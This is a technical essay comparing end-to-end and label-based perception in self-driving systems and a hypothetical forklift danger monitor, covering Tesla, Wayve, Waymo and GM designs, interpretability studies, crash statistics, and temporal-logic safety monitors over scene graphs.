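Elluswamy said in 2026 that Tesla's self-driving software was at least twice as good as manual driving, measured by miles travelled before a collision. Most of those cars had a driver who could take over, so the figure reflects the software and the driver together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its cars, operating with no human driver, had more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over more than 100 million miles. Waymo trains its system end to end but keeps a component that picks out individual objects, so judging by results doesn't automatically favour the design with the fewest labels. The company told the Reuters reporter Norihiko Shirouzu in July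 2026 that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale".

### Wayve's argument from rare events and new cities

Wayve, a London company, has built end-to-end driving systems since 2017. Its early manifesto, *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke et al., 2021), criticises modular systems more specifically than Tesla does. Hawke and colleagues think modern perception algorithms can detect almost anything engineers ask for, but engineers have to decide what to ask for. For example, a list of categories with "pedestrian" and "cyclist" may have no good place for a person walking a bicycle. Hawke and colleagues add that it is extremely difficult to tell whether any such description is enough for every decision the car will face.

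Rare events make this worse. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, who co-wrote the manifesto, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that every drive includes something new. That day, his car had met a road worker rolling out some kind of carpet by a pedestrian crossing. The worker didn't want to step out, and the car had to determine whether it could pass without yielding. Kendall also describes behaviour that emerged from training, such as edging forward at a blind turn until the cameras could see round it. His colleague Vijay Badrinarayanan told Shirouzu that preprogrammed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations that nobody predicted.

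Rules don't help in situations they don't cover, but a network can also fail in a situation unlike its training data, and may do so without any sign of trouble. qwagrox imagines a network that has learned to steer around large, dark, reflective patches and so swerves around a sheet of black plastic. Sural and Rajkumar (2026) found in *DriveSafer* that modern end-to-end planners still have a substantial number of catastrophic failures in safety-critical scenarios. Many of these failures violated physical constraints or safety requirements, which engineers can write down in advance.

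Wayve's evidence on new cities is more concrete. When the company first tried its British-trained system in the United States without American data, performance lagged. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, performance improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data and fortyfold after 400 more. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that training on British, American and German data together improved performance in every region more than local data alone did. Kendall says that each new market has needed much less data than the one before, and that Wayve went from its first drive in Tokyo to giving journalists rides there in four months.

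He also says that safety and smoothness carry over almost uniformly from country to country, while navigation, road signs and local rules need more work. For example, a car that has learned to turn right at a red light in America has to learn not to do so in Germany. The parts of driving that need more work are those that people have already written down as signs and rules. Wayve also measures its success against its own best performance elsewhere, which doesn't tell an outsider how often the car would crash with nobody ready to take over.

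It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a loading bay. A driving network can learn from every ordinary drive, because the car records both what its cameras saw and what the driver did. Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's fleet can produce 500 years of driving a day, from which the company selects the unusual moments. In one, a Tesla began braking hard for a skidding car before that car hit the barrier and bounced back. The score monitor has no driver to imitate, so somebody must go through the footage and rate how dangerous each moment was. A single bay might also produce only a few near misses a year. A company with cameras in thousands of bays could more easily copy Tesla's method.

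### How Kendall would show that such a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Kendall tells Sequoia Capital that Wayve can't simply add data and hope errors disappear, and that the design has to support a "behavioral safety case", one about how the car behaves. He calls it "naive" to expect a complex intelligent machine to be interpretable enough for an engineer to trace an outcome to one line of code.

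The interview doesn't set out the safety case in detail, but the 2021 manifesto gives its main parts. Hawke and colleagues argue that safety depends on the design of the whole vehicle, of which the network is only one part, and on the engineering work of checking it. Engineers can add interpretable methods around the network that can't drive the car but can each stop it from failing in one known, harmful way. The case also relies on a large and constantly updated body of test evidence, for which they cite medicine as a precedent. They also want the network to recognise when it is uncertain and hand over to a simpler system that stops the car.

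For the loading bay, the supplier of the score monitor might measure how many dangerous moments the monitor misses by day, at night and in rain, and repeat the measurements after every retraining. The forklift could also carry a laser scanner that cuts the power if anything comes within half a metre of its front. The scanner wouldn't need to identify the obstacle, and would work even if the network had missed it.

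This plan is in some tension with Kendall's other statements. He tells Sequoia Capital that hybrids of rules and end-to-end learning often get "the worst of both worlds", yet the manifesto's interpretable safeguards are a kind of hybrid. The manifesto also lists the interpretability of failures among the problems still to solve. If a car runs a red light, its engineers need to know whether the network failed to detect the light in bad weather or detected it but wrongly assigned it to another lane. Advocates of labels want to trace failures for the same reason, but Hawke and colleagues hope to find the causes inside a learned representation.

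University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes a method, developed with Wayve, for standardised testing of the datasets behind self-driving systems. Eiichi Akashi, technology chief at Wayve's customer Nissan, told Shirouzu that Wayve's system was the "most advanced" but that it was hard to see how it made decisions. Hawke and colleagues themselves call it an open question how to recheck a learned driving system quickly after each change.

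### The information argument

The chicken legs and the person walking a bicycle are examples of a more general argument. Let $g$ again turn an image into labels, and let $f$ be any rule that uses only those labels. If two different scenes $x_1$ and $x_2$ get the same labels, they must get the same verdict:

$$g(x_1) = g(x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; f(g(x_1)) = f(g(x_2))$$

If one scene is dangerous and the other is safe, the monitor will be wrong about one of them, no matter how $f$ is improved.

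Suppose that on 100 occasions the labelled monitor reports a worker three metres from a moving forklift. On 80, the worker is watching the forklift and will step aside. On the other 20, the worker is looking at a phone and needs a warning. The monitor has no label for where a worker is looking, so its rule must treat all 100 alike. It must either sound 80 needless alarms or fail to warn 20 workers in danger. A network that works directly from the pixels could, in principle, tell the two groups apart.

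A slipping load causes the same problem. As a pallet slides a few centimetres forward on the forks, the label in the scene graph stays "pallet, on, forklift" and changes only when the pallet falls off.

Information theory has a general version of this result, the data processing inequality. If $Y$ is whether the scene is dangerous, $X$ is the image, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, then

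$$I(Y; g(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

Labels computed from an image can't reveal more about the danger than the image itself.

An engineer could add a label for gaze and another for the tilt of the load, but supporters of end-to-end perception also argue that nobody can complete the list beforehand. After an accident, investigators can usually name the detail that mattered, but the next accident may result from a different one, such as a patch of spilled oil or a loose strap. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, made the same point about driving when he told Understanding AI, "There's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer."

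I think this is the strongest argument for end-to-end perception, but it shows only that there is a limit to how good the labelled monitor can be, not that the score monitor will do better. The score monitor also compresses the image, and its designers don't control what it drops. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NTR*, examine driving systems that skip explicit perception and condense the image into a small set of learned "scene tokens". These tokens are trained only through the planning task, which places few constraints on what visual information they hold. Similarly, if no load slipped in the score monitor's training footage, nothing in training would have pushed the network to track tilting pallets.

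Some of the discarded information, such as the forklift's flashing beacon, is also better left out. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *CADET* that planners trained by imitation tend to link driving decisions to things that merely appear alongside them, such as the front of a building. Elluswamy recognises the problem. He estimates that a Tesla receives about two billion units of input for every two numbers it outputs, and the network could learn many false connections between them. His remedy is more and better-chosen data.

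### Trust without explanation

Even if the score monitor worked better, an operator might hesitate to trust a system that nobody can explain. The philosopher Alex John London argues against this hesitation in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium without a settled explanation of how it stabilises mood. They trust these drugs because of evidence that patients benefit. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, showing that a method is accurate can matter more than explaining how it works. A hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it can be explained may harm its patients.

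In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), the doctors and computer scientists Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar conclusion from the failings of explanations. They consider a heat map that highlights part of a chest x-ray in which a network has detected pneumonia. The highlighted region might contain a cloudy patch of lung, the edge of the heart and irrelevant traces of the x-ray machine. The map doesn't show which of these the network used, and a doctor will naturally assume it was the cloudy patch. They prefer thorough testing, including tests on patients from other hospitals, and advise against making explanations a condition of clinical use, though they think explanations can help developers find faults.

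Rudin criticises heat maps on similar grounds but concludes that people should build models they can read, while Ghassemi and her co-authors conclude that people should test the models they have. Their criticism applies to explanations added afterwards, so it doesn't count against a labelled monitor whose rule actually computes the alarm. London's argument does apply to that monitor, because he would choose the more accurate system even if the other one's reasons were genuine.

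The usual reply is that tests cover only the cases tested. Suppose the score monitor detects all of $n$ staged dangers. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the monitor detects all 300 staged dangers, the site can be fairly confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangers like those. That confidence doesn't extend to slipping loads if none of the 300 tests included one. And if the beacon was flashing in every test, a monitor that had learned only to detect flashing beacons would also pass.

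Testing at a second site where forklifts have no beacons would expose that fault. But someone has to choose that site, and test designers, like label designers, cannot list every important detail in advance. Readable rules help a little, because a safety officer can spot a missing clause without simulating an accident.

The drugs London cites are also easier to test than a monitor. Aspirin remains the same compound, whereas Kendall says that Wayve revises its models month by month. Each revision could behave differently from the one its engineers tested. The labelled monitor needs testing too, because only tests can show how often its labels are right.

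### Inspecting a network by removing objects

Engineers can learn something about a black box after training by changing its input and watching the output. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, did this with Alpamayo 1, a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia. They took 210 street scenes from Boston and Singapore, used image-editing software to erase one object at a time, and filled the gap with realistic background. This gave them 3,062 edited images. For each one, they measured how far the model's planned path moved:

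$$\text{AD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert \bar{p}_t^{\,\text{edited}} - \bar{p}_t^{\,\text{original}} \right\rVert$$

Here $\bar{p}_t$ is the car's planned position at time step $t$, averaged over several sampled paths, and AD is the average shift in metres.

On average, the results look sensible. Removing a bus shifted the path by 0.66 metres, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Red lights had a much larger effect than green ones, 0.76 metres compared with 0.23.

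Single scenes were harder to interpret. In some, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road affected the path more than one stepping in front of the car, and in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. When Panda and colleagues repeated the test with different random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank, and about 40% of the top three stayed in the top three. An engineer who ran the test once to explain a particular decision could easily blame the wrong object. The researchers also gave the model one still image from the front camera and blanked its other cameras, so the model may behave differently in normal use.

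They also examined the signal that the network's language component passes to its path-planning component. In about 17% of cases, removing an object barely changed this signal but substantially changed the path. A runtime monitor that checked only this signal would have missed those effects.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased objects to test the explanations that some driving models give. These vision-language-action models take in images and text, and output text and a driving path. When the researchers erased an object that a model had given as its reason for acting, the model's new explanation no longer mentioned it, but its new path didn't always match the new explanation.

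They also edited the explanations, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had each model plan from the altered text. Even in the most responsive model, this shifted the planned path less than a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. With unedited explanations, a newer version of Alpamayo ended up on the side given in its explanation in only 71 of 155 cases, while a model called AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202. Some of Alpamayo's mismatches may come from how the researchers measured direction, since a car that nudges left on a road that bends right still finishes on the right. Even so, the results are a problem for Elluswamy and Kendall, who both suggest asking a driving network in plain language why it acted.

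Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, had more success with a small planner that uses one camera and no labelled stage. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the planner's internal numbers as a few active "features" at a time. Some features responded when the researchers edited a traffic light or a stop sign in the image. Turning individual features up or down changed the planner's steering and braking in predictable ways. This is better evidence that the features affect the output than a heat map would be. Groups of features also matched the car's intended route with 98.3% accuracy, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the planner receives the route as an input.

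At the loading bay, an engineer could erase the beacon from a frame that scored 0.87. If the score fell to 0.2 with the worker and moving forklift still in view, the engineer would have found, without retraining anything, that the model was using the beacon as a shortcut. Panda and colleagues, however, needed a conventional object detector, with its own list of labels, to find the objects they erased. That method would find the forklift and the worker, but it could not erase the tilt of a load or the direction of a worker's gaze.

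## The case for keeping labels beside learned features

Some engineers want both labels and learned features. At Waymo and General Motors, a driving network learns its own features and also produces named objects. The learned features can hold details that no label covers, such as where a pedestrian is looking, while the named objects give engineers something to test and write rules about. Several such systems might display the same labels, but what those labels reveal about a decision depends on how the designers connected the two.

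### Three ways to connect a label

Suppose an encoder turns an image into an embedding $z$, and a decoder $d$ turns the embedding into labels $\hat{c} = d(z)$. The system also has an output $y$, which might be a danger score or a planned path. Designers can compute the output from the labels alone. They can compute it from the embedding and display the labels as a side output. Or they can give the labels to a separate checker $V$ that can block the output. Deleting a label has a different effect in each design:

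| Design | Computation | Effect of deleting "worker near forklift" |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | $y = f(\hat{c})$ | The system recomputes the output without it |
| Side output | $y = f(z)$, with $\hat{c}$ on display | The display changes but the output does not |
| Checker | $y = f(z)$, then $V(y, \hat{c})$ passes or blocks it | The proposed output stays the same, but a block may disappear |

### When the output depends only on labels

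The labelled monitor and the concept bottleneck model both compute their output from their labels, so the labels faithfully explain what caused the output, even when they are false. Engineers can still learn about the system from a false label. When a test car kept stopping near a traffic cone, CW-Net, a display that Motional developed with MIT, showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

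A label on the screen can also hide differences that affect the danger score. In the small bottleneck model for the loading bay, danger equals $\sigma(4 \cdot \text{near} + 4 \cdot \text{moving} - 6)$. If the screen displays "parked" whenever *moving* is below 0.5, an operator watching a worker right beside the forklift reads "parked" both when *moving* is 0.05 and the danger score is 0.14, and when *moving* is 0.45 and the score is 0.45. A rule that receives only the word avoids this problem but loses the network's uncertainty, which is one of Elluswamy's complaints about interfaces between modules.

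### When the label is a side output

Engineers can leave the output connected to the embedding and attach extra decoders to the same embedding, each of which learns what is usually called an *auxiliary task*. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists several auxiliary tasks that researchers have added to driving networks, including marking which parts of an image are road or vehicle, estimating depth, and predicting how other road users will move.

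During training, engineers add the errors together:

$$L = L_y\big(f(z)\big) + \sum_k \lambda_k L_k\big(d_k(z)\big)$$

$L_y$ is the error in the main output, $L_k$ is the error in side output $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the weight on $L_k$. Every term adjusts the encoder, so the embedding has to hold the information needed to predict the labels, but no term makes $f$ use that information.

Suppose the embedding for the loading bay has just two numbers. The first, $z_1$, is 1 when a worker is near the forklift, and $z_2$ is 1 when the forklift's beacon is flashing. The label decoder uses one and the danger score uses the other:

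$$\text{near} = z_1, \qquad \text{danger} = \sigma(6 z_2 - 3)$$

If a worker walks up to a forklift with a broken beacon, the screen correctly displays "worker near forklift", but the danger score is 0.05. If the beacon flashes in an empty bay, the screen correctly reports that nobody is near, but the score is 0.95. The danger score follows the beacon even though the label is correct. Nobody would notice this in ordinary footage, because workers and flashing beacons usually appear together.

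A correct side output can still help an investigator locate a fault. If a car hits a pedestrian whom its display had marked, the embedding probably held enough information to find that pedestrian, so the fault is more likely in the planning. An omitted pedestrian is weaker evidence about where the fault lies, because the encoder may have lost the information or the label decoder may have failed to extract it.

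Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable End-to-End Driving Model for Implicit Scene Understanding*, built a model of this kind and tested it in a driving simulator. It condenses one camera image and three successive lidar scans into an embedding of 8 × 8 × 1,024 numbers. A planning branch turns the embedding into four future positions for the car. Four other branches run in parallel and produce:

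- the positions of other road users, now and in the near future;
- an overhead map of lane lines and drivable road;
- the state of traffic lights and the presence of stop signs;
- the weather.

Each branch applies its own weights to the embedding's 1,024 channels, so the planner could give almost no weight to a channel that the traffic-light branch relies on. Sun and colleagues want planning to dominate the training. They describe the side outputs as giving a "partial observation" of the embedding, which is fair because the embedding contains 65,536 numbers and the side outputs are four readable summaries of them.

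Wayve has argued against handmade descriptions of the road, but it has used side outputs for years. Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019) describes a car that learned to drive from 30 hours of human driving. Its encoder also had to support separate decoders for naming the parts of a scene, estimating depth and estimating motion. This was meant to make the features more robust to changes in weather and time of day, which can make the same street look very different. Wayve's road tests indicated that these features were critical to driving efficiently in the real world, and the company partly credits them for the small amount of driving data it needed. In workshop slides from the same year, Kendall (2019) called semantics, motion and geometry "necessary (but not sufficient)" for driving, and said the features should also be optimised for the driving task itself. On this view, labels are mainly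 useful for training the network.

Wayve's later work also uses readable outputs to show people what a network is doing. InfoQ (2022) describes its research model MILE as predicting future embeddings and planning with them. Decoders can turn those predictions into pictures, so an engineer can see the predicted street. In 2023 Wayve launched LINGO-1, a model that describes driving in words, partly to answer the criticism that end-to-end networks are black boxes. But a plausible picture or sentence can be just as disconnected from the decision as the label in the two-number example. Manalu and colleagues found mismatches between driving models' explanations and their paths, which is a reason to test that connection.

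### When a label can block the output

A checker takes the proposed output and the labels, and passes the proposal only if it breaks no rule:

$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } V(y, \hat{c}) = \text{pass} \\ \text{a safe fallback} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An autonomous forklift in a loading bay might use a learned planner to propose paths and a checker to stop the forklift if a path comes within two metres of anything labelled "worker". The label is a causally faithful explanation of any such stop. If the checker lets a path through, the labels show only that the path broke none of the rules, not why the planner turned left around a pallet instead of right.

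A camera that only raises alarms has no path to block, but a designer can still let the labels overrule it. The site could sound the alarm if the danger score exceeds 0.8 *or* the two-metre rule is met. The labels could then break a silence but never cause one. The chance of missing a danger would be

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{score misses}) \times P(\text{rule misses} \mid \text{score misses})$$

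If the score misses 10% of dangers and the rule misses 20%, independently of each other, the pair misses only 2%. If the rule fails every time the score fails, the pair misses 10%, and the rule catches no additional dangers. Much of a checker's value therefore depends on whether it fails at different times from the system it checks. The score and the rule will both miss a worker hidden from the only camera by a pillar, or one whose information is lost in a shared encoder before the score or the label decoder can use it.

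False labels can also make the checker veto safe actions. If the network labels a coat on a hook as a worker, the checker stops the forklift, even though the planner would have driven it past the coat safely. A rule that is too simple can cause a bad veto even when the labels are correct. A checker that never let a car enter the oncoming lane would block the path that Elluswamy wants the car to take around the puddle.

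### How Waymo combines them

In December 2025 Waymo described the model behind its driverless taxis. The car processes a scene in four steps:

1. A *sensor fusion encoder* combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces objects, information about what they are, and embeddings, quickly enough for the car to react to sudden hazards.
2. A *driving vision-language model*, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets camera images with the help of general knowledge about the world. If a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it is clear, this model can prompt the car to turn around anyway.
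3. A *world decoder* takes in the results from both, predicts what other road users will do, and generates paths for the car. It also produces signals for checking those paths.
4. A separate *validation layer* on board the car checks the paths.

The parts of Waymo's model pass embeddings to each other, and during training the error signals travel back through the whole model, as they do in Tesla's and Wayve's systems. Beside the embeddings, Waymo also keeps "compact, materialized structured representations", which are explicit records of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road.

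Waymo says these records allow safety checks while the car is driving, make large simulations efficient, and provide feedback for training and for the *Critic*, a system that evaluates the car's driving. For simulation, Waymo can generate synthetic camera and lidar data from a structured description of a scene, so engineers can test the car in situations it has never encountered. This use is unrelated to explaining the car's decisions.

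The names also let engineers test one part at a time. Understanding AI explains that engineers who know what is in a scene can check whether the encoder found all of it. But even Waymo's "objects" may be only partly readable. Understanding AI suspects that the encoder resembles an earlier Waymo research system, which divided a scene into objects but described each one with a learned list of numbers. If so, a person could see that the car had found a pedestrian, but not what it had recorded about the pedestrian's head, arms and legs.

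A pedestrian shown on a Waymo display is good evidence that the system detected someone. It is weaker evidence of why the system chose its path, because the world decoder can use embeddings as well as labels, and Waymo's account does not specify how much it relies on each. If the validation layer blocked a path because of that pedestrian, the label would explain the block.

Waymo gave more detail in August 2026 in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. Part of its argument is one that Tesla or Wayve could also make. Waymo says the industry's early systems had separate modules for pedestrians, cars and green lights, and that this "modular spaghetti" becomes unmaintainable at scale. It now prefers fewer, larger models that let data determine what is relevant, "rather than brittle human priors". Yet the preceding lesson praises detailed maps as a powerful "prior",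 and such a map is a labelled description of the road made before the drive begins.

In the next lesson, Waymo departs from pure end-to-end driving and calls the validation layer "non-negotiable". The layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if a path breaks one of them or risks a collision. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it isn't a short list of readable rules. This may help it handle justified exceptions to traffic laws, such as driving around a puddle, but an engineer might struggle to explain some of its vetoes as a result.

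Waymo also calls the layer independent, but the world decoder produces signals for validation, so the layer may get some of its information from the model it is checking. If it relied heavily on those signals, it could also miss a cyclist whom the encoder missed.

These companies disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. All of them train large networks end to end, but they differ over whether to keep explicit objects inside the network and how much independent checking to put around it. Even that difference may be shrinking. Understanding AI points out that Wayve's own diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", but could find no details about it.

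### GM's compound AI

Pratik Agarwal, GM's director of onboard autonomy, argues for a similar design in *Compound AI* (2026). Shared encoders turn sensor data into embeddings, and perception decoders turn the embeddings into output that people can read, such as a map and the tracks of other vehicles. The part that generates the car's path receives both the embeddings and the decoded output. Guardrails then check the path against physics, drivable space and safety margins.

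Agarwal thinks an end-to-end model needs more than guardrails. Guardrails make the car safer, but engineers still can't easily see how the model reached its decision, test its parts separately or train it with less data. GM therefore uses labels during training as well. For example, the training process can penalise a path that hits a labelled vehicle or crosses a labelled road boundary.

The decoded tracks may seem redundant, since the path generator already has the embedding from which they came. In terms of information, they are. If $\hat{c} = d(z)$ and $Y$ is the right path, then

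$$I(Y; z, \hat{c}) = I(Y; z)$$

A network with unlimited data could learn to identify vehicle tracks itself, but with limited data it may learn faster if another part of the system has already found the vehicles. This fits Agarwal's claim that structure raises the "performance floor" for a given amount of data. A wrong label also need not make the network's output wrong, because the embedding kept beside it may still hold the right information.

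Using both labels and learned features sacrifices some of the clarity that Agarwal promises. He argues that readable perception makes behaviour explainable to engineers and regulators, but a path generator that receives both may use only one. Engineers could test this by deleting a vehicle's track while leaving the embedding unchanged. If the path stayed the same, the displayed track would not have been necessary for that decision. Agarwal's article explains the design but includes no measurements comparing it with the alternatives.

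### Waymo's safety record

The best-documented evidence that a combined system can work comes from Waymo's taxis. Through June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
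|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

For serious injuries, that means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

Waymo takes its crash data from reports that US law requires it to file, and its human benchmark from police records and mileage data. It leaves freeways out of the human figures and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published an earlier analysis by Waymo's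 researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, independently reached a similar overall conclusion. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

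These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's service is safer than human driving where it operates. They can't show how much the labels contribute, because they compare a whole service with human drivers. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar, follow detailed maps and operate in cities with little snow, and Waymo tests its software extensively in simulation before each release. The human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Comparing Waymo with Tesla wouldn't isolate the effect of the labels either, since Tesla relies mainly on cameras and most of its cars have a driver who can take over.

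A fair test would use two fleets with the same sensors, maps and routes, one of them running a model retrained without explicit objects. It would take a great many miles. Suppose removing the labels raised the injury-crash rate by 20%, from $r_1 = 0.67$ to $r_2 = 0.80$ per million miles. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each fleet would need to drive roughly

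$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(r_1 + r_2)}{(r_2 - r_1)^2} \approx 680 \text{ million miles}$$

That is about two and a half times as far as Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

Simulation would be a quicker way to measure what the validation layer adds. Waymo could record every path the layer blocks, replay the scene without the block, and count how many of those paths end in a crash. To measure what the labels add, engineers would also have to compare the layer with one that used only embeddings.

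## Can safety rules be checked on a labelled scene?

The alarm rule at the loading bay concerns only whether a worker is within 2 m of a moving forklift at a given moment. Many safety requirements also concern what happens next. A site with autonomous forklifts might require that whenever a worker is within 2 m of a moving forklift, the forklift stops within 3 frames of video. Software can check such a rule by building a scene graph for each frame, running a query on each graph that returns true or false, and evaluating a formula over the sequence of answers. The last two steps are exact, but the first depends on a neural network and accounts for most of the difficulty.

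### Turning a sentence into a formula

*SD4AS* (Toledo, 2025), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Virginia, defines a small query language for the second step. One function keeps only the objects with a given attribute, and another follows relations of a given type. For the loading bay, a query could keep the forklifts whose state is "moving", follow the "within 2 m of" relations back to any workers, and count those workers. Let $p$ be true in a frame if that count is above zero, and let $q$ be true if the forklift is stationary.

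The third step uses temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. Three operators are enough here:

- $\mathbf{G}\,a$, "always": $a$ is true in this frame and in every later one.
- $\mathbf{F}\,a$, "eventually": $a$ is true in this frame or in some later one.
- $\mathbf{F}_{\le k}\,a$, "within $k$ steps": $a$ is true in this frame or in one of the next $k$.

The rule then becomes

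$$\mathbf{G}\,(p \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 3}\, q)$$

The part in brackets is automatically true in any frame where $p$ is false, so the rule sets a deadline only when the labels show a worker near a moving forklift.

### Six frames and one missed worker

Suppose a forklift approaches a worker and finally stops in frame 6.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 2.6 m | 1.9 m | 1.7 m | 1.5 m | 1.3 m | 1.2 m |
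| $q$: forklift stationary | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| $p$ with correct labels | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| $p$ with the worker missed in frame 2 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

With correct labels, $p$ first becomes true in frame 2, so the forklift has to be stationary by frame 5. It is still moving in frame 5, so the monitor reports a violation.

Suppose glare makes the network miss the worker in frame 2 only. The first deadline then runs from frame 3 to frame 6. The forklift stops in frame 6, so the monitor passes an unsafe trace even though five of its six frames have correct labels. If the network missed the worker in every frame, $p$ would never be true and there would be no deadline to break.

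Software can compile the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states, so a live monitor doesn't have to store the video and re-evaluate the formula from the start. For this rule the states are "no deadline", "three frames left", "two left", "one left" and "violation". With correct labels, the automaton enters "three frames left" in frame 2 and reaches "violation" in frame 5. With the missed worker, it starts counting one frame later and returns to "no deadline" in frame 6.

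The example has only one forklift. If a second one were parked in the corner, a query for any stationary forklift would be true all day, and the rule would never fail. $p$ and $q$ have to refer to the same forklift, so each forklift needs an identity that lasts from frame to frame.

### Scene-graph monitors for driving

Toledo, Trey Woodlief, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer built monitors of this kind and published them in 2024. They wrote nine properties based on the Virginia driving code, such as staying out of the opposing lane. Three properties had an adjustable threshold, such as the time allowed for crossing a junction. The team tried three values for each threshold, which made 15 monitors.

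Their stop-sign property shows what a more complicated formula looks like. Let $s$ be true when a stop sign controls the car's lane, and $h$ when the car has halted. $\mathbf{X}$ means "in the next frame", and $a\,\mathbf{U}\,b$ means that $a$ stays true until $b$ becomes true:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\neg s \land \mathbf{X}s) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(s\ \mathbf{U}\ (h \lor \mathbf{G}s))\big)$$

Under this formula, once a new stop sign controls the lane, the car must halt before the sign stops applying. Because of the final $\mathbf{G}s$, a car that is still approaching the sign when the recording ends does not violate the formula. In one simulated drive, the car came under a stop sign's control at 21 seconds, was still moving at 22, and had passed the sign by 23, when the automaton entered its violation state. The formula is weaker than the law because a car can satisfy it by halting well short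 of the line.

The team tested three driving systems, InterFuser, TCP and LAV, on ten routes each in the CARLA simulator. They found 188 violations out of a possible 450, counting at most one per monitor on each route.

Some of the 188 violations reflect how the rules were written more than how the cars drove. Thirty come from a rule against steering right in the rightmost lane, which every system broke on every route. The rule counts any steering to the right, so a car that follows a right-hand bend breaks it. Another 17 come from a rule against stopping without a reason. The researchers found no justification for nine of these stops. In four others, the car was waiting behind a vehicle beyond the rule's seven-metre limit, and in the remaining four, a traffic light was changing from red. The researchers had to choose the seven-metre limit themselves because the law gives no distance and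 only forbids following more closely than is "reasonable and prudent".

Building and annotating a graph took 288 milliseconds on average, and evaluating all the properties took another 67. The team therefore ran the monitors twice a second, often enough for manoeuvres that last several seconds. At a loading bay, three frames at that rate would take 1.5 seconds. A forklift moving at 2 m/s would travel three metres in that time, farther than the distance at which the rule takes effect.

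Toledo also estimates how much traffic law such formulas can express. Of 207 sections in the Virginia code, 114 apply to self-driving cars. The language can fully express 87 of these (76%) and parts of another eight. Four sections, including the ban on "reckless driving", are too vague. The other 15 require the monitor to follow a particular vehicle over time, as in the example of the two forklifts. Without this tracking, a rule against being too close to a vehicle in two successive frames would wrongly flag a car that changed lanes and was close to a different vehicle each time.

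### Drawing a rule as a graph

*Abstract Scene Graphs* (Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle, 2025) argues that translating a rule into a textual query language invites errors and makes the result hard to discuss with people who don't know the language. It proposes drawing the rule instead, as an abstract scene graph. The drawing shows the objects and relations that a scene should contain, with conditions attached, such as a velocity of zero for an obstacle or a minimum distance between two vehicles. The graph of a real frame satisfies the drawing if part of that graph has the same kinds of objects and relations, includes the car itself, and meets the conditions.

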